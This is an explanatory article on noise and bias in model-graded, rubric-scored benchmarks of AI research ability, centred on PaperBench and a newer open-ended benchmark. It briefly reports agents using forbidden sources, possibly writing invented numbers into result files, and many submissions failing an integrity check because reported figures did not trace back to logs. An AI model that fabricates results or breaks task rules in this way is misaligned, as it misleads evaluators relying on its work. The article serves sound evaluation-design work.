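# Grading Noise in Rubric-Scored Evaluations of AI Research Ability

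## How a rubric-scored research evaluation turns a submission into a number

A rubric-scored research evaluation tests how well an AI agent does scientific research by having a grader check its work against a long list of written requirements, called rubric items. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, writing code, running it, reading the output and choosing a next step, often for hours. One complete attempt at a task is a run, which ends when the agent hands in a submission containing code, logs, results and sometimes a finished paper. The grader is usually a second language model, and "judge" refers to that model together with its prompt and tools. The judge gives a separate verdict on each rubric item, and a formula combines the verdicts into one score. A grading pass is one complete grading of a submission by one judge.

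AI companies use such scores to estimate how much AI research a model could do by itself. The best-known example is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), which has agents replicate published machine learning papers and proposes the result as a measure of autonomy for the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The score depends on the judge as well as the agent. A second grading pass can return a different score, another judge may be stricter, and a human expert may disagree with both.

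### Why research output needs a rubric

Many tests of AI systems need no judge because a program can check the answer. Benchmarks based on Kaggle data-science competitions compare an agent's result with the scores that won medals for human entrants. RE-Bench (2024) supplies a scoring function for most of its seven research-engineering problems.

Nobody has a program that can grade the replication of a whole paper. Two faithful replications may share no code and store their results in different files, and each contains hundreds of decisions that can go right or wrong independently. Human experts can grade replications, but Starace and colleagues found in preliminary trials that a single submission took an expert tens of hours. Even at the 12 hours and $100 an hour assumed in their cost comparison, grading three runs on each of 20 papers would cost $72,000 for every agent tested. Their model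 judge costs about $66 a submission, or just under $4,000 for the same 60 submissions.

A rubric breaks the judgment of a submission into many narrow questions. A judge that cannot reliably tell whether an agent has replicated a reinforcement learning paper may still be able to tell whether a particular piece of code sorts a reward signal into 32 bins, which is an item from PaperBench. A language model could instead give a single overall mark, as a conference reviewer does. This takes little work, but the question is vague and the model sees only the manuscript. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, raises the second problem for systems that write whole papers, since a review of the manuscript does not establish that the reported results hold.

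### From submission to score in PaperBench

Each of PaperBench's 20 tasks is based on one paper that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) singled out as a Spotlight or an Oral in 2024. The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities. It must write code from scratch that reproduces the paper's experiments, including a script named reproduce.sh that runs everything. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to infer from the paper what matters. It may not use the authors' own code. The evaluators searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and gave a score of 0 to the 10 runs, out of 646, in which the agent had used a forbidden source.

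When the agent stops, the evaluators copy its submission to a fresh virtual machine with one GPU and run its reproduce.sh script there for up to 12 hours. The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, probably because most of them attempted little. The script produces result files and a log, reproduce.log. Running the code again lets the evaluators distinguish results that the code produces from numbers that the agent merely wrote into a file during its run.

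Grading then begins, using a rubric that is a tree. The root represents reproducing the paper's core contributions, the branches below it represent single contributions and their parts, and each leaf is one requirement that a submission either meets or fails. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's original authors corrected and approved it. This process took multiple weeks per paper. The drafters split requirements until they judged that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. The smallest has 69, and the largest, for a paper on training neural networks to solve physical equations, has 1,963.

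The judge scores every leaf 1 or 0. A parent node's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, with weights the rubric's writers chose to reflect each child's importance relative to its siblings. This averaging continues up to the root, whose score is the Replication Score. An agent's benchmark result is its mean Replication Score over the papers. Because leaves are scored only 1 or 0, all partial credit comes from the averaging, and how much one verdict can change the total depends on the leaf's position in the tree.

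### What the judge reads for each item

PaperBench's judge, SimpleJudge, grades rubric leaves one at a time and independently. The parts of the submission it receives depend on the leaf's type. The counts in the table are sums over the 20 rubrics.

| Item type | What the judge decides | Files it may see | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | whether the source code appears to implement the requirement correctly | documentation, source code, reproduce.sh | 3,674 |
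| Execution | whether a particular step took place when the script ran | documentation, source code, reproduce.sh, reproduce.log | 4,076 |
| Result Match | whether the output contains evidence of a particular result from the paper | documentation, reproduce.sh, reproduce.log, files that the script created or changed | 566 |

Result Match items come closest to what replication means, and a rubric could in principle contain nothing else. Starace and colleagues added the two other types to reward partial progress, since an agent may write correct code and then fail to run it. They also ruled out a rubric of only Code Development items, because nobody can fully establish that code is correct by reading it. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant, nevertheless skips the fresh execution and has the judge grade only those items. Its scores correlate weakly with scores on the full benchmark (a Pearson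 correlation of 0.48 for OpenAI's o1).

SimpleJudge grades Result Match items without access to the source code. If a Python file wrote out invented numbers instead of computing them, the judge could notice only when grading Code Development and Execution items. A submission without a reproduce.sh receives 0 on every Execution and Result Match item, whatever else it contains.

For each item, SimpleJudge's prompt contains the paper, the item's text and the relevant files. The PaperBench paper is inconsistent about how much of the rest of the rubric the prompt contains. According to the main text, it contains the entire rubric, but the appendix lists only the addendums, the item's direct ancestors and the siblings that precede it. Anyone who rebuilds the judge has to choose between these versions, and the choice could well change verdicts on items whose wording depends on neighbouring items.

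A long submission may not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. SimpleJudge first filters the files, keeping only source code, documentation and configuration. For Result Match items, it keeps documentation and text files likely to hold tables of results, provided they are newer than the start of the re-execution. If the remaining files fit with 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to spare, SimpleJudge puts them all into the prompt. Otherwise, the judge model ranks the file names by relevance to the item, and SimpleJudge adds the top ten files in that order until the space runs out. The judge model then writes its reasoning and a verdict, and another model, GPT-4o, extracts the 0 or 1 from that text. This uses an average of about 50 million input tokens per submission, or about 120,000 per item.

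The model ranks files by name before reading them, so an agent that puts its training loop in a file called utils2.py may lose credit for an item it satisfied. Because the judge repeats the ranking for every item and every pass, two passes over the same submission can use different evidence.

### The open-ended case

PaperBench has the advantage that each paper already exists, so its authors can state what a replication should contain. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for research that nobody has done yet. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of United States national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers that would merit publication if done well. One direction is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to reduce the number of random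 probes that a method for modelling atoms requires. About half of the directions are exploratory and have no single quantity to optimise, so the agent must first work out which experiment would answer the question.

The agent receives the original paper with its code and data and a task specification, and it submits a follow-up paper, the code and the execution logs. There is no reference answer, so the submission is judged against the conditions that the scientist set for a successful follow-up. These conditions became two rubrics for each direction. The integrity rubric covers whatever would make a submission untrustworthy regardless of its findings, such as numbers in the paper that do not trace back to the logs. The direction-specific rubric covers the required deliverables and the scientific success conditions. An AI agent drafted the specifications and rubrics from the scientists' answers,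 and the scientists then made 112 edits. The specification states every condition so that an agent cannot fail because of a requirement it had no means of knowing. In PaperBench, people wrote the rubrics and hid them from the agents.

Lee and colleagues also used a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, in a harness like those coding agents use, which lets the model open files and run commands by itself. This judge does not depend on a fixed shortlist of ten files, though it can still fail to open the one that matters. It graded each submission four times, and an item counted as satisfied only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. Nine agents each produced one submission per direction, 135 in all. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity rubric, but the share of items an agent satisfied on the direction-specific rubrics ranged from 44% to 84%.

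### PaperBench scores from 2025 and 2026

PaperBench's original agent scores date from early 2025 and are no longer current. The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, and o1 averaged 13.2%. On a subset of three papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. SimpleJudge, running on OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, produced all these scores.

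In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported PaperBench scores of 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Claude Fable 5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.8 for the older Qwen3.7-Max. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks...* (2026), these scores came from the company's internal runs and had not yet been independently verified.

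Agents have plainly become much better at PaperBench since 2025, but it is hard to tell how much better from the two sets of figures. Qwen published its row of scores without naming the judge or giving a margin of error, and The Decoder's report does not identify the judge either. The agent set-up also affects scores. In 2025, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when the evaluators removed its option to stop early and prompted it to work step by step. With that same set-up, it scored 43.4% on the Code-Dev variant. PaperBench scores are therefore only loosely comparable when the judge, variant and agent set-up are not given, and a gap of two or three points between models at the top of a company's table may mean very little.

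### Noise and bias

Suppose that a panel of careful experts would give some submission 40 points out of 100, and that a model judge grades it four times and returns 46, 49, 47 and 50. The judge's average is 48. The scatter around 48 is noise, the part of the error that changes when somebody repeats the grading. The eight points between 48 and 40 are bias, which stays put. Forty more passes would pin down the figure of 48 very precisely and bring it no closer to 40. In symbols,

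reported score = true score + bias + noise,

and averaging over *n* independent passes divides the variance of the noise by *n* while it leaves the bias alone. The four passes in *Into the Unknown* are a remedy for noise of this kind. They offer no protection against a judge that misreads the same item in the same way each time.

What counts as noise depends on which parts of the evaluation change between repetitions. A judge's severity, meaning how strict it is on average, is a constant bias if the evaluator always uses that judge, but it varies between gradings and behaves like noise if the evaluator draws a new judge model each time. It therefore helps to distinguish the sources of variation in a score.

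Noise first enters during the run, because an agent that attempts the same paper twice writes different code. Starace and colleagues therefore ran each agent three times per paper. *Into the Unknown* has only one submission per agent and direction, so its results cannot separate an agent's luck on a problem from its skill. Grading adds more noise because model calls are not deterministic, as the PaperBench team acknowledges of its own judge. SimpleJudge makes such calls when it ranks files and again when it reaches a verdict. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a re-implementation in a public collection of evaluation code, separates the run from the grading. One command has the agent produce submissions and saves them in a folder, and another scores the folder, with the judge model as a setting. An evaluator can thus grade the same submissions ten times without running the agent again.

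The choice of judge model is a source of variation, and its effect can be large when the grading question is loose. *RECLAIM* cites a result from Tang and colleagues (2025), whose AI-Researcher system writes whole papers. Depending on the judge model, between 13.64% and 81.82% of those papers were rated comparable to the human original. The judges compared papers overall instead of grading thousands of narrow items as in PaperBench, so this range is not a good guide to how much scores would vary under a detailed rubric.

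The rubric is one of many that competent people might have written. The PaperBench team concedes that there are "many different realizations of our paper rubrics which are no less valid". Another equally defensible rubric would give the same submission a different score, and regrading with the existing rubric would not reveal the difference.

Finally, the score depends on which papers were chosen. The PaperBench team filtered out papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from human participants, then approached 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help. A different 20 papers would have produced a different average. Starace and colleagues respond to the concern that the dataset is small by pointing to the thousands of individual requirements on which they evaluate agents. Having many requirements reduces the effect of scattered errors by the judge, which partly cancel out.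 It does much less to reduce the noise from the choice of papers, because the items in one submission tend to pass or fail together. For instance, a missing reproduce.sh fails 1,837 of the 1,963 items in the largest rubric. For estimating how an agent would do on other papers, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 20, the number of papers, than to 8,316, the number of requirements.

### Measuring agreement between a judge and a human

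To measure a judge's errors, an evaluator has human experts grade some submissions item by item and compares their verdicts with the judge's. The share of items on which the two agree is a natural summary, but often a poor one. In an invented example, the human finds that the agent met 10 of a submission's 100 items.

| | Judge passes the item | Judge fails the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: requirement met | 5 | 5 | 10 |
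| Human: requirement not met | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If a human marks 10 of 100 items as met, and a judge agrees on 5 of those and on 85 of the 90 unmet items, their raw agreement is 90%. A judge that failed every item without reading anything would also score 90%, because it would agree with the human on all 90 unmet items. When most items fail, as they did for every agent in PaperBench's main experiment in 2025, raw agreement mostly reflects how many items fail.

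F1 avoids this by leaving out the items that both graders fail. It combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human confirms, here 5 out of 10. Recall is the share of the truly met items that the judge passes, again 5 out of 10. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here equals 0.50. The judge that fails everything has a recall of zero, and by convention an F1 of zero. PaperBench's F1 of 0.83 for its o3-mini judge, an average over papers, is a number of this family. F1 does depend on which verdict counts as the positive one. If the evaluator computes it for "not met" in the same table, precision and recall are both 85 out of 90 and F1 rises to 0.94.

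Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement and subtracts what chance alone would give. If the judge in the table handed out its 10 passes at random, it would agree with the human on a pass in 0.10 × 0.10 of cases and on a fail in 0.90 × 0.90, together 0.82. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so here (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1. The judge that fails everything has a kappa of exactly 0, although its raw agreement with the human was just as high.

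The table also gives two error rates that relate more directly to scores. The false-pass rate is the share of unmet items that the judge passes (5 of 90, or 5.6%), and the false-fail rate is the share of met items that it fails (5 of 10, or 50%). In this example, the judge and the human each pass 10 items, so if all items carry equal weight, the errors cancel and the submission gets the correct score, even though the judge fails half of the items the agent met.

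Kappa changes with the share of rubric items the agent met, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with a 10% false-pass rate and a 10% false-fail rate has a kappa of 0.80 if the agent met half of the items, but 0.59 if the agent met a tenth. Kappas from two benchmarks, or from a weak and a strong agent on the same benchmark, are therefore not directly comparable.

Because scores have risen since 2025, a judge can now also reach high agreement by passing every item without reading the submission. If an agent really meets 93 of 100 items, such a judge reaches 93% raw agreement. Its F1, with "met" as the positive verdict, is 0.96, far above the 0.83 of PaperBench's careful judge, but its kappa is 0.

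## The same judge grading the same submission twice

Repeat-grading noise is the change in verdicts when an evaluator grades the same submission again with the same rubric, judge model and prompt. It is the cheapest part of the error to measure because it requires no human experts or new agent runs.

### Why a verdict changes

A language model writes one token at a time, and the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model computes. Two gradings of the same item therefore diverge at some word, and the reasoning can differ from there. In one pass the judge may look first at the learning-rate schedule, find it missing and fail the item. In the next it may look first at the optimiser, find it correct and pass the item without checking the schedule.

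Longer reasoning probably gives a judge's grades more room to vary. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a judge graded 400 code patches five times against fixed rubrics, both with no reasoning effort and with medium effort. Every pooled measure of variability was lower without reasoning. The test compared only repeatability, so a judge that reasons may still be right more often.

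An evaluator can reduce this variation, but not remove it, by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as a judge at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed and still got different scores between runs. OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs under those settings. The usual explanation is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the grouping affects the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

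The judge may also read different files on each pass. SimpleJudge can do this because it ranks the files again each time. The agentic judge that Lee and colleagues used can also investigate differently, for example by recomputing a number from the logs on one pass and taking it from the submitted paper on another. A missed file can change the verdicts on many items at once, unlike a stray word in the reasoning.

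The verdict can also change when a second model extracts it from the judge's reasoning, as GPT-4o does for SimpleJudge. If the reasoning ends with something like "largely satisfied, although one seed is missing", the second model could extract either verdict. Scores can also change when judges can answer "unresolved" or "not applicable", because the scoring code has to turn those answers into credit or no credit.

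Evaluators sometimes mistake other kinds of variation for judge noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete reruns of LiveMCPBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with total scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%. In each rerun, the agent attempted the tasks again, and the default scorer wrote new criteria for each task before judging it. The range therefore combines variation from the agent, the rubric and the judge. Isolating the judge's noise would require re-scoring the same attempts with the same rubric.

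### Borderline items produce most of the noise

A simple model gives each item a probability *p* that the judge passes it on any one grading, with passes independent of one another. Two passes disagree if the first verdict is a pass and the second a fail, or the reverse. Each of these has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so

probability that two passes disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

If a judge marks a rubric item as met with probability *p* each time it grades a submission, two independent gradings disagree on that item with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 2% for an item with *p* = 0.99, 18% at 0.9 and 50% at 0.5. In a rubric with 90 items at *p* = 0.99 and 10 at *p* = 0.5, two gradings will disagree on about seven items on average, five of them among the 10 borderline items.

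*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers some direct evidence for this in a stability test of Jev, a model that returns the probability that a requirement is met. Over five passes on RiceChem, a set of student answers to chemistry questions, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once. All of these verdicts were on items with an average probability within 0.1 of one half. Jev's reported probability is not the formula's *p*, which is the share of gradings that result in a pass, but the two are related because a small change in the reported probability changes the verdict only when that probability is close to the threshold.

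The effect on the total score depends on whether items change together. Suppose a rubric has 400 equally weighted items, of which 360 are settled and 40 have *p* = 0.5. Two passes will disagree on 20 items on average, or 5% of the rubric, whether or not the items change together. If the items vary independently, gains and losses mostly cancel, and the two total scores will typically differ by about one point out of 100. If all 40 items instead depend on one results file that the judge opens half the time, the two scores will be identical in half of all cases and 10 points apart in the other half. Evaluators should therefore report the spread of total scores as well as the share of unchanged verdicts.

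The number of passes also matters when comparing published figures. The chance that all *K* verdicts on an item agree is *p*^*K* + (1 − *p*)^*K*. For an item with *p* = 0.9, this is 82% over two passes, 66% over four and 35% over ten. A judge with 90% unanimity over five passes is thus much steadier than one with 90% agreement over two.

### The consistency study in Into the Unknown

Lee and colleagues measured repeat-grading noise by having two judges each grade 52 actual research submissions four times under the same policy, then counting how often all four of a judge's gradings agreed. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness.

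The benchmark turns its two rubrics into three gates: integrity, completeness (the required deliverables) and sufficiency (the scientist's conditions for success). The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals, which Lee and colleagues computed by resampling whole papers.

| What had to be the same in all four gradings | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade of the submission | 86.5% [78.8, 94.1] | 57.7% [47.1, 68.0] |
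| Whether it passes integrity | 86.5% [78.8, 94.1] | 69.2% [57.7, 80.8] |
| Whether it passes integrity and completeness | 100.0% | 78.8% [68.6, 88.5] |
| Whether it passes all three gates | 100.0% | 98.1% [93.9, 100.0] |
| Rating of a single direction-specific item | 89.7% [88.4, 91.0] | 94.9% [93.9, 95.8] |
| Rating of a single integrity item | 87.6% [85.3, 89.7] | 92.7% [90.4, 94.6] |

Claude rated single items more consistently than Astra on both rubrics, but its decisions about whole submissions were less consistent at every gate. A submission passes a gate only if it passes every item, so an item that fails in all four gradings settles the result, and without such an item one changed verdict can reverse it. With 40 items that each pass independently 99% of the time, a submission clears the gate in only 67% of gradings, and two gradings disagree about it 44% of the time. Lee and colleagues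 suggest that Claude's changed verdicts were more often on items that decided the outcome, while Astra's were more often on submissions that already failed for other reasons.

Astra's perfect agreement in the third and fourth rows is little evidence of its reliability, because it never passed any of the 52 submissions on both integrity and completeness. Claude passed 11 of the 52 on both gates in at least one of its four gradings but not in all four. One submission passed all three gates in at least one of Claude's gradings and failed in at least one other. The benchmark's headline result, that none of 135 submissions met all the conditions, therefore depends on Astra's verdicts and on the rule for combining them.

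The integrity row is more informative because Astra's four gradings disagreed there on 7 of the 52 submissions. If the sample is typical, about 18 of the benchmark's 135 submissions have an integrity result that can change from one grading to the next, nearly as many as the 21 that passed integrity in the final results. Each agent's integrity pass rate rests on only 15 submissions, so grading noise alone could easily change the number that pass by one or two.

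The item-level figures measure whether all four gradings agree, so they make the judges look noisier than a comparison of two gradings would. If an item's four verdicts split three to one, three of the six possible pairs of gradings disagree, and if they split evenly, four do. Astra's 10.3% of direction-specific items without unanimity therefore means that two gradings would disagree on roughly 5% to 7% of items. Lee and colleagues also counted "unresolved" and "not applicable" as separate ratings, and some changes between such categories would not alter a score.

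### Repeat tests on other material

The remaining repeat tests use non-research material. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted one medical error in a copy of each answer and checked whether the rubric score dropped. They labelled each of 1,921 pairs a win, a tie or a loss for the original answer. When the same judge, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, graded the pairs again, 1,669 received the same label (86.9%, Cohen's kappa 0.765).

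These figures describe pairs of answers, and agreement on individual criteria must have been considerably higher. Nearly 58% of the pairs were ties, and a tie generally remains a tie only if no verdict on either answer changes. HealthBench has about 11 criteria per question, so each tie depends on about 23 verdicts. If only ties could change, changing about 1% of verdicts would be enough to produce the observed disagreement. Farrow and colleagues give the same explanation for why different judges disagree about these labels. As with the integrity gate, an outcome that depends on many verdicts amplifies small amounts of noise in them.

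Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score 200 outputs per task ten times on each of four measures, such as whether an output is faithful to its source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of a single output had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 across the ten runs. Averaging over 200 outputs reduces this noise considerably if the errors are independent. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading the ranking as a set of broad tiers.

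In other repeat tests, judges ranged from almost perfectly consistent to fairly noisy. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), GPT-4.1 graded 473 tasks that agents had attempted alone three times, and the gradings agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two gradings) of about 0.99. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), five gradings of answers to questions about software were unanimous on 99.2% of items. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a language model called Luna gave the same verdict twice on only 71 of 82 items (86.6%). The second grading bypassed the response cache, which can otherwise return the stored first answer and make a judge look perfectly consistent.

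These differences probably have as much to do with the questions as with the judges. Whether an agent completed a task is often clear, so most items have a *p* close to 0 or 1. In most of these tests the judge also graded a short answer, whereas a research submission can contain hundreds of files, so the results may understate the noise in research evaluations. None of the tests re-graded a fixed set of paper replications, which an evaluator would need to do to measure the repeat noise in a PaperBench score. Such a test should start from what Starace and colleagues call the executed submission, the folder after the reproduction script has run. Running the script again before each grading could change the results and add variation that doesn't come from the judge.

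### Averaging and voting over several passes

An evaluator who has graded an item *K* times can average the verdicts or take a vote. Averaging scores the item by the fraction of gradings it passed, so an item that passed three of four gradings earns 0.75. The average still has expected value *p*, but its variance falls to *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, so four gradings halve the standard deviation.

Voting turns the verdicts back into a single yes or no, which a gate needs. Under the three-of-four rule of *Into the Unknown*, a two-two tie counts as a failure, so the probability that an item earns credit is

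*p*⁴ + 4*p*³(1 − *p*),

where the first term is the chance of four passes and the second the chance of exactly three. The table compares the rule with a simple majority of five, which cannot tie.

| Chance that one grading passes the item | Chance under 3 of 4, ties fail | Chance under 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 6% |
| 40% | 18% | 32% |
| 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 68% |
| 80% | 82% | 94% |
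| 95% | 99% | over 99% |

The three-of-four rule lowers the expected credit for every item with a *p* below about 0.77 and slightly raises it for items above that point. The largest loss is about 22 percentage points, for items that pass a little over a third of the time, and the largest gain is about 5. A submission with many borderline items therefore scores lower than it would with averaging. If 10 items out of 100 have *p* = 0.5, then in expectation averaging credits five of them and the three-of-four rule credits about three.

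Lee and colleagues describe their grading procedure in two ways, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the benchmark's figures. In describing the set-up, they say they report an item-level average over four gradings, but in the caption of the results table they describe a vote in which an item passes only if at least three of the four gradings pass it. If many items were borderline, the vote would give somewhat lower item pass rates than the average.

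Voting also reduces disagreement much more on some items than on others. For an item with *p* = 0.95, two single gradings disagree 9.5% of the time, but two separate three-of-four votes disagree less than 3% of the time. For an item with *p* = 0.5, disagreement falls only from 50% to 43%. More passes will not settle a truly ambiguous item, but evaluators can use them to identify the ambiguous items, which is a good reason to publish the individual verdicts along with the vote.

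Strict gates benefit most from voting. In the earlier example of 40 items that each pass 99% of the time, the chance of clearing the gate rises from 67% with one grading to about 98% with the three-of-four rule. The rule therefore makes submissions that are sound throughout more likely to pass, and those with a few doubtful items less likely. Counting ties as failures makes sense if wrongly certifying a submission is the worse mistake, but on an integrity rubric it also means that a submission can fail even though two of its four gradings found no fault.

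### Errors that recur in every pass

Repeated grading cannot remove a judge's bias. Suppose a submission does not meet a requirement, but the judge passes it 80% of the time because it mistakes a code comment for the implementation. Averaging more gradings brings the item's credit closer to 0.8, when the correct value is 0. Taking the majority of five gradings is worse, because it gives full credit 94% of the time.

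Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows that a judge's scores can be consistent but inaccurate. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Their scores agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

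| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation over the three scores | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The repeat noise was less than half a point, so even an unlimited number of passes would have barely changed the excess of 23 or 9.5 points. LLaMA was also the more repeatable of the two judges but the less accurate, so an evaluator who chose between them on repeatability would have picked the wrong one.

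Tiwari's judges are small, old models that gave whole answers a mark out of 100, so we can infer little from the size of the gap about a frontier model that checks narrow rubric items. But stronger judges also make recurring errors. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded the RiceChem student answers in two separate runs, matching the human grader on 661 of 819 verdicts in one and 663 in the other. Changes on individual items could have cancelled out in these totals, but one criterion points to a systematic cause. On an item about partial explanations, the judge tended to give credit where the human had given none, and its kappa was −0.385, which is worse than chance. A third run would not fix such an item, which needs clearer wording or a different judge.

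Three runs of the main judge in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, likewise reached kappas of 0.704, 0.696 and 0.690 against physicians' verdicts. The gap between these kappas and perfect agreement was many times larger than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues also treat reproducibility and agreement with experts as separate questions. They chose Astra as their benchmark's default judge because its decisions on whole papers were more reproducible, and they separately tested its verdicts against criticisms made by the scientists who had set the problems.

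## Different judge models and judge versions

Switching to a different judge model can change scores in ways that regrading with the same judge would not reveal. The new judge may be stricter with every agent, score strong and weak agents closer together, or favour some agents over others. Most benchmarks exist to compare agents, so evaluators mainly need to know which of these changes can alter a ranking.

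### Severity, spread and interaction

A difference in severity between judges shifts every agent's score by the same amount. A difference in spread changes the gaps between good and bad submissions. A judge-by-agent interaction depends on whose submission is being graded. For example, one judge may give a particular agent more credit, relative to the others, than another judge does. In this invented example, four judges score the same three agents out of 100.

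| Agent | Original judge | Stricter judge | Judge with a narrower spread | Judge with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 55 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 42 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 32 | 45 | 43 |

The stricter judge scores every agent eight points lower, so their order doesn't change. The judge with the narrower spread also keeps the order, but it halves the gaps between agents, so noise can more easily swap neighbouring ones. Only the judge in the last column ranks B above A. Its average over the three agents is 50, the same as the original judge's, so an evaluator who compared only averages would miss the change in order.

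On a rubric of yes-or-no items, these effects depend on the judge's error rates. Suppose a submission truly meets a share *m* of its equally weighted items, and the judge has a false-pass rate *f* and a false-fail rate *g*. The expected score is then

*m*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *m*)*f* = *f* + *m*(1 − *f* − *g*).

If a judge fails 10% of the met items and passes 10% of the unmet ones, an agent that meets 80% of the items scores 74 and one that meets 20% scores 26, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 48. If the judge instead never passes an unmet item but fails 20% of the met ones, the two agents score 64 and 16. This stricter judge lowers the strong agent's score by 16 points and the weak agent's by only 4. A change in severity therefore also changes the spread of scores on such a rubric, and treating it as an equal shift for every agent is an approximation.

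The expected score rises with *m* as long as *f* + *g* is below 1, which holds for any judge that does better than guessing. Two judges with fixed error rates will therefore rank the agents in the same order, apart from noise. They can disagree systematically only if a judge's error rates differ between agents. This can happen without favouritism, for example when a judge relies heavily on the README file and so wrongly fails more items for an agent that writes short READMEs.

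A difference in severity alone can still reorder agents if the benchmark counts submissions above a pass mark. Suppose agent A scores 70 on each of three papers, while agent B scores 95, 95 and 40. With a pass mark of 65, A passes three times and B twice. Under a judge that is 10 points stricter, A never passes and B still passes twice. *Into the Unknown* has such strict gates, and its two judges apply different standards to them, since in the consistency study only Claude Opus 5.5 ever passed a submission on both integrity and completeness.

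### How far apart judges are

Essays are short and cheap to grade, so every judge can grade every essay several times. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models from four providers score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored each essay three times on the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

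The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it, a range of 219 points. All 12 judges correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves it unchanged. A judge's correlation with human scores therefore doesn't show an evaluator how high its scores will be.

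Trained people differ much less. On each of four sets of English essays, two human graders' average scores were at most 1% of the scale apart, while those of 11 judge models spanned 15% to 33% of it. The gap is partly due to comparing the range across 11 judges with the difference between only two people. After allowing for that, Sunkavalli found that the judges' averages varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human ones.

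Because every judge graded every Portuguese essay, Sunkavalli could also split the variance of the scores by source.

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay interaction | 14.3% |
| Judge-by-topic interaction | 1.0% |
| Repeated grading by the same judge | 7.8% |

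The judge-by-essay interaction is nearly as large as severity and almost twice as large as repeat-grading noise. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 59 points on a single essay. Averaging an agent's scores over a benchmark of 20 papers would reduce this to about 13 points if the judge's biases were unrelated from one paper to the next. Averaging would not reduce a bias for or against something that recurs in all of an agent's submissions, such as its writing style. The essays came from many students, so they can't be used to estimate the size of that bias.

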